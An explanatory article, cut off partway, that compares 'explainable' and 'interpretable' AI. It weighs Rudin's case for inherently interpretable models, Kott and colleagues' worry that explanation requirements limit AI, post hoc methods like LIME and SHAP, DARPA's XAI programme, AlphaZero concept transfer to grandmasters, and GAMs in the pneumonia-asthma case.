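# Interpretable versus explainable AI: does requiring explanations limit what AI can do?

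## What do "explainable" and "interpretable" mean?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. Some people use "interpretable AI" as another name for this field, while others use it for a rival to it. The field dates back to the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists, and interest in it revived as machine learning spread. A machine learning model is a formula or procedure that a computer fits to past examples to make predictions about new cases. Nobody writes its rules by hand, and it may contain millions of numbers.

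Many researchers regard explanations as a condition for trusting such models. Others think requiring them has drawbacks. In *Cybertrust*, Kott, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020) warned that forcing a system to explain itself could confine it to what humans can follow, and they asked for "interpretable" AI instead. (The journal version of their paper lists Igor Linkov as first author.) The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had also asked for interpretable models in place of explained ones, but she wanted to get rid of the opaque models that Kott and colleagues wanted to keep.

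### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 20%. One applicant has a low income and missed a credit card payment last year. The model estimates her risk at 40%, so the bank turns her down.

The model may be a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. According to Rudin, this happens when the function is too complicated for anyone to understand or when its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of arithmetic, are usually too complicated to understand, whereas a secret model may be quite simple. Either way, the applicant learns only that she was refused. The bank can check its records to see how often the model has been right in the past, but a loan officer looking at her file can't tell whether this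 refusal was a mistake.

An inherently interpretable model has a form that people can read directly. It could be a short list of rules ("refuse if the applicant missed a payment in the past year and earns under $30,000"), or a set of curves, one for each variable, whose values add up to a score. An applicant who reads the rule can see what would have changed the result and check whether the bank has her facts right. That check matters because data errors can be common. COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin points out that if the people entering them make typing errors 1% of the time, over half of the forms will contain at least one. A loan officer who knows that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month can also see that the rule doesn't include it, and adjust.

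With a post hoc explanation, the bank keeps its black box and runs a separate method afterwards to explain the output. The explanation might attribute 17.5 percentage points of the applicant's risk to the missed payment and 12.5 to her income. She can then dispute these reasons or work on them, and the bank can use them to spot a model that relies on something absurd. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model computed, but a list of reasons can look plausible without being faithful.

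### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME needs no access to the model's internal workings. It makes many altered copies of a case, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits a simple formula $g$, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula is chosen to minimise $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $f$ is the black-box model, $L$ measures how poorly $g$ matches $f$ around the case $x$, $\pi_x$ weights the copies by their closeness to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The feature weights in $g$ are the explanation, and they hold, at best, for cases close to $x$.

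*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it jointly. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and adds the facts of the case one at a time. Suppose the average predicted risk is 10%. Adding this applicant's low income raises the estimate to 20%, and adding the missed payment raises it to 40%, so income seems to account for 10 points and the missed payment for 20. In the other order, the missed payment raises the estimate from 10% to 25% and income raises it from 25% to 40%, so each seems to account for 15 points. SHAP averages over all the orders, which gives 12.5 points for income and 17.5 for the missed payment.

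Those shares add up to exactly 30 points, the gap between the average prediction and the actual one. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that only one way of dividing the credit has both this property and two others: a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Calculating the exact shares requires a prediction for every subset of the features, and 20 features have over a million subsets, so practitioners approximate. One approximation treats the features as independent, although income and debt in loan data are related.

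Saliency maps do a similar job for images. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes a method that takes the network's score for a class, such as "dog", and calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change that score (the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel). The pixels that would change the score most appear brightest. Computing the whole map takes only one backward pass through the network.

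These methods can expose a model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some machine learning training, first without explanations and then with LIME's. After the students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Snow is easy for LIME to identify because it occupies patches of the image that LIME can grey out. The same team acknowledge that LIME could not explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image.

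Saliency maps have a more worrying record. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods produce maps that, like the output of an edge detector, depend on neither the model nor the data it was trained on. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods tested fully passed the checks. One check used a network trained on handwritten digits with random labels. The network could do no better than guess, yet many methods still produced a sensible-looking map for a picture of a zero. Even a sound map can be uninformative. Rudin shows a picture for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. They show which parts of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses them.

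### Two words, several meanings

Rudin calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject, for instance that a larger debt should never lower the estimated risk. She uses "explainable machine learning" to mean building a second model to describe a black box. She offers no single test of interpretability because what counts as readable differs between fields. She also allows for degrees, from models in which a reader can see how all the variables act together to models with one light constraint, like the one about debt.

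*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws the distinction differently, defining the words by what goes on in a person's head. An explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation is what the output means to someone with a purpose. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. The distinction is based on a psychological theory that people store both the exact details of what they see and its gist, and prefer to use the gist to make decisions.

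Broniatowski illustrates the difference with another example, a system that advises doctors on antibiotics for sore throats. Its explanation would show each symptom multiplied by its coefficient, giving a 5–10% chance of bacterial infection. Its interpretation would be that antibiotics will almost certainly not help this patient, could cause unpleasant side effects and would promote resistance that harms others. The interpretation includes values and consequences that are not in the formula. He also draws a loan system as a ladder, with the recommendation at the top and, beneath it, the credit score, the neural network that computes the score, the computation and the hardware. Asking "how?" leads down the ladder, and asking "why?" leads up. For the refused applicant, an answer near the bottom would be a table of coefficients, while an answer near the top might be that the bank wants a longer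 record of on-time payments.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, makes the same distinction. Explainability concerns how a system reached a decision, interpretability concerns why it did so and what the decision means to the user, and transparency concerns what happened in the system. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

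Under these definitions, Rudin's readable models are not automatically interpretable. Broniatowski argues that rule lists, decision trees and linear formulas make sense mainly to readers with data science training, and can leave a decision maker without the context she needs to apply her own goals. A neural network could also be interpretable in the NIST sense while remaining a black box, if its output came with the right context.

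Many authors ignore both distinctions. Broniatowski himself cites Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim's definition of interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present" output in terms a human understands, which defines interpretability partly by explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, note that some writers equate the two. They argue that a neural network is always explainable, because someone can in principle set out every node and every step of arithmetic. This is still an explanation however many steps it has, but nobody can understand it. They define interpretation as anything that turns one explanation into a more understandable one, as LIME does.

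Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, sort systems differently. They call a system interpretable if a user can study how it mathematically maps inputs to outputs, and comprehensible if it produces words or images that help the user make sense of an output. They reserve "truly explainable" for a system that constructs the line of reasoning itself instead of leaving that to the user. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) reports that there is still no consensus on what interpretability is.

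Work on neural networks, including large language models, has made another use of "interpretability" common. Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering a trained network to work out which internal parts do what. It is entirely about mechanism, so it would belong under explainability in NIST's vocabulary. In Rudin's vocabulary, a network that needs this kind of analysis is a black box.

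Kott and colleagues published before Broniatowski's report, but they use the two terms much as NIST does. They define explainability as the extent to which an algorithm's "internal mechanics can be explained in human terms". Interpretability concerns what a recommendation means for a particular decision or mission, and an operator can grasp that meaning without understanding the computation. Kott and colleagues expect users to find this meaning largely by changing the inputs and seeing how the recommendation changes. Broniatowski, however, treats information about how inputs affect outputs mainly as an aid to developers who want to explain a model. He doubts that it gives ordinary users much meaning by itself, though he allows that an interactive display such as Google's What-If tool may help some of them get the gist.

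So both sides could use the slogan "interpretable, not explainable" while giving the bank opposite advice. Rudin would advise it to replace the neural network with the rule list, and she denies that this has to reduce accuracy. Kott and colleagues would let the bank keep the network, but would give the loan officer controls for varying the applicant's income and debts, and a stated confidence level for the recommendation.

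| Source | "Explainable" | "Interpretable" | Can the bank's neural network qualify as interpretable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | A second model describes a black box | People can read the model itself | Not as a black box |
| Broniatowski and NIST | Someone can describe the mechanism behind an output | The user grasps what the output means for the purpose at hand | Yes |
| Kott and colleagues | Human terms are enough to describe the internal mechanics | The user can place the output in the context of the decision | Yes |
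| Erasmus and colleagues | Someone can set out how the output arose, however long that takes | Someone can turn that account into a more understandable one | Yes |
| Doran and colleagues | The system constructs its own line of reasoning | The user can study the mathematics from input to output | Unlikely for most users |

The phrase "inherently interpretable model" keeps Rudin's sense apart from "interpretability in the NIST sense".

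### Must a post hoc explanation be wrong?

Rudin begins her case against post hoc explanation by supposing that an explanation $g$ gives the same output as the black box $f$ in every case. The bank could then discard $f$ and lend on the basis of $g$, which people can read, so it never needed a black box. If the black box does something that no readable model does, any readable account of it must disagree with it somewhere. Rudin therefore writes that "Explanations must be wrong." An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the refused applicant cannot tell whether hers is such a case. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, had already conceded part of this, writing that complete faithfulness is often impossible for anything short of a full description of the model.

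Rudin's further argument seems more damaging, because it applies even where $g$ and $f$ agree. ProPublica, a news organisation, built a linear model of COMPAS scores in which race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation that cites a defendant's race could therefore match COMPAS's predictions without being faithful to how it calculates them. She suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

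The first argument shows that a simpler stand-in for the whole model must fail somewhere, but not how often, or whether it fails in cases that anyone cares about. LIME aims to match the model only near one case, and SHAP's shares, added to the average prediction, give the model's exact output for the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers whose workings they knew, each of which used at most ten features for any prediction. LIME recovered over 90% of the features that the classifiers used. This is evidence against the critics' stronger claim, as reported in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), that any correspondence between explanation and model is a matter of chance. But these models were small and readable, and a large neural network has no known list of features against which to check an explanation.

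The argument also assumes that an explanation is a substitute model that gives an output for every case. Some explanations cover only one case, such as "With an income of $40,000 you would have got the loan." The bank can verify this claim by running the model again, and it may be true without replacing the model. Rudin could object that such a statement leaves out too much to be useful, as she does with saliency maps. That is a separate objection, and its strength depends on what the applicant needs to know.

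Erasmus and colleagues point out that a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, can approximate a neural network as closely as anyone likes. In practice, trees that closely match useful networks are very large, and cutting them to a readable size makes them less accurate. This is roughly the choice Rudin describes between an exact explanation and one that is easier to read than the original model.

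Philosophers have given a bolder reply, accepting that explanations are partly false but denying that this matters. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, observes that science is full of idealisations, deliberate distortions that help people understand a phenomenon. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that inherently interpretable models are simplifications too, and that a simplification can still be informative if its users stay aware of where it departs from the truth. The argument depends mostly on that condition. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down. According to Broniatowski, SHAP users do not get enough information to work out when its description stops applying, although Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can at least report an estimate of its own fit. The comparison with inherently interpretable models is also weaker than it looks. Because a rule list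 is itself the model that refuses a loan applicant, it gives a complete account of how the model reached that refusal, even if it simplifies the world and gives a poor account of who repays loans.

Rudin also argues that if people cannot know whether an explanation of a black box is right, they cannot know whether to trust the black box itself. This follows only if explanations are the sole grounds for trust. A bank might have other grounds, such as a long record of tested predictions.

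How useful a post hoc explanation is depends on its purpose. An engineer looking for bugs in the bank's model can treat LIME's output as a lead and check it. But the applicant and the bank may have opposed interests, and *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that post hoc explanations are of very limited use in that situation. Even for standard algorithms on simple datasets, the paper finds that nobody can settle, even in principle, which of the possible explanations is right, because a complicated black box has no single true reason for its output. Explanations can also be unstable. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) cites earlier work in which a marginal change to the input drastically changed the explanation but not the prediction, so two nearly identical applicants might be refused for different stated reasons. It also notes that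 anyone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging a different system's approximation. If the applicant proves that her stated reason is mistaken, she has found an error in the approximation, and the bank can still stand by the 40%.

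## Why might requiring explanations limit what AI can do?

The objections so far are mostly that a post hoc explanation may misdescribe the model. Kott and colleagues worry about a drawback that would remain even if every explanation were accurate. Suppose the bank's neural network predicts defaults better than its loan officers do because it picks up patterns they would never think of. If the bank is allowed to refuse people only for reasons that make sense to a loan officer, it may have to stop using those patterns and lose the advantage of having the network.

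### The 2020 argument

Four of the paper's five authors worked for US Army organisations, and the users they mostly have in mind are operators deciding whether to act on a machine's advice. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI processes are useful but "too complex for human cognition".
2. A key advantage of AI may be that it avoids human-like behaviour where that behaviour is not optimal. Some game-playing programs beat people because they deviate from known human strategies, not because they improve on them.
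3. People understand a process, and typically accept it, only if it conforms to ways of thinking they recognise.
4. Requiring AI to explain itself therefore constrains it to "the same values and limitations that have always underpinned human decisions". Getting the full benefit of AI may mean excusing it from explaining itself.

The argument also assumes that the AI is right more often than a person with the same time and resources. Kott and colleagues infer from this that someone who disagrees with the AI should, on average, follow it anyway. That is good advice for a person who knows nothing else about the case, but they describe a case in which the person knows more. After a cyberattack, an AI system might recommend disabling an application on the compromised computer without taking into account that, as the person knows, a mission depends on the application.

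The word "values" in the conclusion is odd, because Kott and colleagues want AI systems to capture the decision maker's values. Their real objection is to the limitations. They write cautiously that letting humans into the black box "may jeopardize AI's true power", and they allow that some explanation is possible, for instance through saliency maps. They do not measure how much any explanation requirement has reduced performance. The first two premises make it likely that some useful systems are hard to explain, but requiring explanations reduces performance only if it changes the system or what people do with its output.

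### DARPA's programme and its graph

Kott and colleagues were responding to the Explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes it as a four-year programme that began in May 2017 and funded 11 teams to build explainable systems and another to study the psychology of explanation. It was meant for people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's alerts to report and which are false alarms.

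Gunning and Aha write that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. The methods that perform best, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, are the least accurate. They illustrate this with a "notional" graph, one that does not plot measurements, which places other methods between these two. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) observes that authors often take the trade-off for granted, while others doubt that it exists.

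DARPA treated the trade-off as a problem to solve, and funded three strategies for making systems more explainable while keeping performance high:

- "Interpretable models" are learning methods that produce more structured or causal models, such as rule lists.
- "Deep explanation" changes a neural network, or the way developers train it, so that it learns features that are easier to explain or generates explanations itself.
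- "Model induction" experiments on a finished model from outside and infers an approximate explanation, as LIME does.

So DARPA did not ask developers to accept worse predictions in exchange for explanations, and only the first two strategies change the system that makes the predictions. The programme also did not require anyone to provide explanations. Kott and colleagues' argument applies better to a strict rule requiring explanations than to the research they were criticising.

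Some of the programme's results did not fit the graph. In slides from 2021, Matt Turek of DARPA reported that Guided Zoom, a technique researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built from explanation algorithms, made image classifiers more accurate. It checks whether the evidence behind a network's guess resembles the evidence the network relied on in training, and can correct the guess if it doesn't. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird pictures, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The network remained a black box, so these figures don't show whether readable models can match it, but they do show that work on explaining a model can improve its performance.

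### Other versions of the worry

David Weinberger, a senior researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, put the point more bluntly in a 2018 Wired op-ed, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency*. Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* covers a longer version, in which he argues that people building models cut the variables down to a number their minds can handle. In his view, deep learning is valuable because it can deal with more complexity and nuance, so simplifying its processes until people can understand them would defeat the purpose of using it.

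The philosopher Rémy Demichelis makes a similar case in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024). He argues that neural networks are useful because they adapt to situations that rigid rules don't cover. If developers froze rigid rules into a network to make it explainable, it would lose that adaptability, and an old-fashioned rule-based program could do the job just as well. He also recalls a Jorge Luis Borges story about a map as large as the empire it depicts, which is useless because it leaves nothing out. He says an explanation has to contain less information than the model, just as a map has to contain less than the territory. A defender of explanations could use this comparison to argue that developers can give a simple explanation of a model without simplifying the model itself.

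Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, ask the reader to imagine a theory of cancer as complete as the best theories in physics. Such a theory would be so mathematical that only specialists could interpret it, and ordinary doctors would find it as opaque as a neural network. Emmert-Streib and colleagues suggest that an AI system may not need an explanation in plain language if its error rate on new cases is acceptably low. They point out that countries have used nuclear power for decades although the politicians responsible for it cannot follow the physics. The philosopher Alex John London similarly notes that doctors use drugs that work for unknown reasons. The nuclear comparison seems weaker than the cancer one, because politicians can rely on engineers who understand reactors, while a bank may have nobody who understands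 its neural network in the same way. Emmert-Streib and colleagues still want developers to compare opaque models with explainable ones first, and to prefer the explainable ones where they solve the problem well enough.

### The case for requiring explanations

Weinberger also belonged to the group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists who wrote the most developed defence of requiring explanations, *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017). The paper recommends that, for now, AI systems be held to a standard of explanation similar to the one people already face. If a human would have to explain a decision, so should an AI system. Under a weaker standard, people could escape accountability by leaving decisions to AI, whereas a stricter one would make developers spend resources or limit performance to provide explanations that nobody is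 entitled to.

The defence rests on what people want to know when they ask for an explanation. A loan officer can explain a refusal without describing the signals in her neurons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what were the main factors in the decision, would changing a certain factor have changed it, and why did two similar cases come out differently? The bank can answer all three by running its model on altered inputs, without simplifying the model or revealing how it works. To find out whether race affected a refusal, for example, it can change only the applicant's race and see whether the result changes.

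Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore propose separating the explanation system from the AI system. For an input $x$, the AI system predicts $\hat{y}$, and the explanation system produces a readable rule that makes its own prediction $\tilde{y}$. The explanation is faithful near $x$ if $\tilde{y} = \hat{y}$ for $x$ and for small changes to it. Anyone with access to both systems can test this, so a regulator could require faithful explanations in a certain share of cases, or in certain kinds, and let the AI use more complex logic in the few that need it.

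This definition removes much of the disagreement with Kott and colleagues. They offer varying the inputs as an alternative to explanation, while Doshi-Velez and colleagues count it as explanation. A bank that gave its loan officers the controls Kott and colleagues want would already be some way towards meeting the standard.

Requiring explanations is hardest to defend when people lack the right words. A self-driving car receives sensor readings, and someone has to translate them into terms such as "tree" or "street sign" before an explanation can use them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that this usually takes a large set of examples labelled with those terms. The translation is much easier if the law specifies the terms in advance than if a court asks about a new one afterwards.

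DARPA's researchers also wanted explanations to help people and machines work as a team. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the programme, draws on research on team coordination that found team members need to be able to predict one another. It concludes that machines must be observable and understandable to work as members of a team. On this view, an accurate system that surprises its operators can still make the team perform worse, so the system's accuracy alone does not show how much an explanation helps or harms the team.

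### Three ways a requirement could bite

A rule could restrict which models developers may build. If the bank may use only models that its staff can read, it has to choose from a smaller set. Let $M$ be all the models it could build and $R$ the readable ones among them. Then

$$\min_{m \in R} \text{error}(m) \;\ge\; \min_{m \in M} \text{error}(m).$$

The best readable model cannot beat the best model overall, but it may match it, and the formula gives no reason to expect a large gap. The bank also has to find a good model using limited data, and a complicated model can fit chance patterns in past loans and then do worse on new ones. The size of the gap in practice has to be measured, and Rudin denies that there has to be one.

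A rule could also lead developers to train a model for both accuracy and clear output. They might minimise $\text{error}(m) + \lambda \cdot \text{difficulty}(m)$, where the second term measures how hard the model's output is to explain or check. If $\lambda$ is zero, only error counts. A larger $\lambda$ favours output that is easier to follow, even if it contains more errors. Researchers who train language models to write solutions that others can check have measured this loss of accuracy, which they call a legibility tax.

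Finally, requiring explanations could leave the model unchanged but stop people from acting on correct advice that they cannot understand. Doshi-Velez and colleagues concede that even if the AI system finds the best solution, the person responsible may discard it for a worse one whose explanation is more appealing or easier to defend in court. They consider this counterproductive, since AI is valuable partly because it finds patterns that people cannot.

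A post hoc explanation neither restricts the choice of model nor changes its training. The bank can run LIME or SHAP on its neural network without making the network's predictions any worse. So if a rule requires only such an explanation, the claim that explaining AI ties it to human limits is wrong about the model. The bank does have to pay for the engineering and for the time staff spend reading the explanations, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that this could put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

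This reply leaves two versions of the argument unanswered. The first is about rules that require faithful explanations in every case. If existing methods cannot explain a network well enough, the bank has to replace or retrain it, so the rule does restrict its choice of model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and how often a system can be explained, because a strict requirement might rule out solutions that don't reduce to factors people understand. The second version is about people who refuse to act on an explanation that doesn't convince them. Kott and colleagues seem to have both in mind, since they describe forcing AI to conform, which is a change to the system, while their third premise is about what people will accept.

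Requiring people to accept a model's explanation before they follow it can lower accuracy if the explanations don't help them tell when the model is right. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the bank's model is right about 90 of 100 applicants, a loan officer is right about 80, and they disagree about 20. The model must then be right in 15 of the disagreements and the officer in 5, and both are right about 75 of the other 80 applicants. If the officer always follows the model, she gets 90 right. Now suppose she follows it only when its explanation convinces her, which happens in two-fifths of the disagreements whether or not the model is right. She follows it in 6 of the 15 cases where it is right and overrules it in 3 of the 5 where it is wrong, so she gets 84 right, 6 fewer than by always following the model.

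But suppose the explanations help her tell good advice from bad, and she follows the model in 12 of the 15 and overrules it in 4 of the 5. Then she gets 91 right, which is better than always following the model. She would get this result if the explanations exposed the model's mistakes, and the first result if they only made its advice sound familiar. Kott and colleagues expect that explaining a counterintuitive recommendation may not build trust, but the outcome here depends on whether she trusts the right recommendations. The same is true of their own proposal, since an officer who varies the inputs and dislikes what she sees can also reject good advice.

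### Can people learn from superhuman chess?

Chess is a good test of the premise about non-human strategies because people have studied the game for centuries and programs play it far better than they do. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations inside its neural network, so the way it plays is not entirely non-human.

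Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the part that people do not share. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues picked positions in which a stronger and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these probably call for something it learned late in training. For each position they compared the line of play that the search favoured with inferior lines. Every board position produces a long list of numbers inside the network, and they looked for a direction $v$ among those numbers along which the favoured line always scored at least as high as the inferior one:

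$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the list of numbers after $t$ moves of the favoured line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the list after $t$ moves of the inferior one. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$ pushes most entries to zero, so each direction depends on relatively few of the network's internal features. To find plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They treated each direction as a candidate concept.

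Many candidates were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. They trained the early version on some of these positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the concept better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original set.

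Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last rounds, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

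| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's lines | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and four players are too few to show much more than that. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves, although Schut and colleagues think this less likely because grandmasters routinely search for non-obvious ideas.

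One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king, but the benefit appears only a few moves later, when White can give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. This exchange leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but losing if it is not. The grandmaster's score on the concept behind this puzzle rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

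That paragraph explains one plan, and a club player could follow it, but it doesn't explain the concept behind the plan. The grandmasters received no name or description for any concept, because the method doesn't produce one. They learned from examples, much as chess students learn from themed puzzles. Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions afterwards but warn that these may not capture the concepts fully, and they admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The study therefore shows that people can learn parts of superhuman play, but not that anyone can explain superhuman play as a whole or even put the learned parts into words. The discarded candidates don't measure how much is unteachable either, since many were useless or already known.

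The result is mixed for the 2020 argument. It supports the second premise, since AlphaZero found strong ideas that go against principles grandmasters rely on. But it also undermines the idea that human understanding is a fixed limit, at least for world champions with time to study. The grandmasters had trouble finding AlphaZero's ideas, but called them "clever" and "very nice" after seeing them played out. Examining AlphaZero did not reduce its playing strength, because researchers studied the finished system without changing it. Restricting AlphaZero to moves a grandmaster would have thought of would therefore weaken it, but requiring it to show its reasoning to a grandmaster afterwards would not.

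## Do models that people can read predict less accurately?

Researchers have often compared readable models with black boxes on tabular data, such as medical or credit records with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them. The result depends a good deal on which readable model they test. Short rule lists and straight-line formulas, the readable models people tend to picture, are usually not the most accurate ones.

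### A sum of curves

A generalized additive model, or GAM, often does better. It has a separate curve for each variable. To make a prediction, a computer reads off the height of each curve for the person in question and adds up the heights:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = \beta + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_p$ are the facts about the person, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$ is the prediction, $\beta$ is a starting value shared by everyone, and each $f_j$ is a curve fitted to past data, called a shape function. The function $g$ converts the prediction to a scale on which these terms can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, with probability $q$, it is usually the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, so no total can produce a probability above 100%.

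Suppose the bank fits a GAM with a starting value of −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. (The numbers are made up.) The income curve is 1.1 at $20,000, falls steadily to 0 at $50,000 and stays there. A loan officer could read it aloud as "The less you earn below $50,000, the riskier we think you are, and above $50,000 your income makes no difference." The refused applicant's income of $28,000 adds 0.8 and her missed payment adds 1.0, so the total is −0.4, or a risk of 40%. She can check this result with a calculator because these numbers, unlike LIME's weights, are the model's own calculation.

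Everyone who earns $28,000 gets the same 0.8, whatever else is true of them. This makes the curve easy to read but limits the model, because a missed payment might be a worse sign in someone with a low income than in someone with a high one. Developers can allow for this by adding a few terms that each depend on two variables, which people can read as a coloured grid. Each added term may improve the predictions, but it gives the reader more to take in.

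*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) explains that generalized additive models (GAMs) are more accurate than simple linear models because their curves can take any shape. Many recent comparisons use a version called the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds each curve from many small decision trees.

### The asthma patients

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a hospital dataset. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same records had learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

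The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the model to send them home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they had no way to tell what else of this kind the neural network had learned. They decided the network was too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression, which is a GAM whose curves are all straight lines.

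Caruana and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using a GAM with some two-variable terms. Their model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time the developers could see the mistake in a single term and remove it without changing the rest. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the same kind of model was about as accurate as the best black-box models.

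An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the asthma problem. The test records came from the same hospitals, where asthma patients also got intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have scored well. Removing the asthma term could have lowered the score. Someone with medical knowledge had to look at the model and notice that the term made no sense. A post hoc method such as SHAP might also have drawn attention to asthma, but a neural network has no single asthma term to delete.

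### Rudin's claim and the Rashomon set

Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She is mainly talking about structured data with meaningful variables, where she says complex and simple classifiers often perform about equally well if the data is properly prepared. She objects to DARPA's graph of the trade-off partly because it is unclear which algorithms it compares. She says it would be unfair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018 and conclude that readable models are less accurate.

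One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, the system with more than 130 factors. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well. That alone could mean only that COMPAS is a poor black box, but Rudin adds that standard machine learning methods do no better than readable ones on this problem, even when researchers define rearrest in many different ways.

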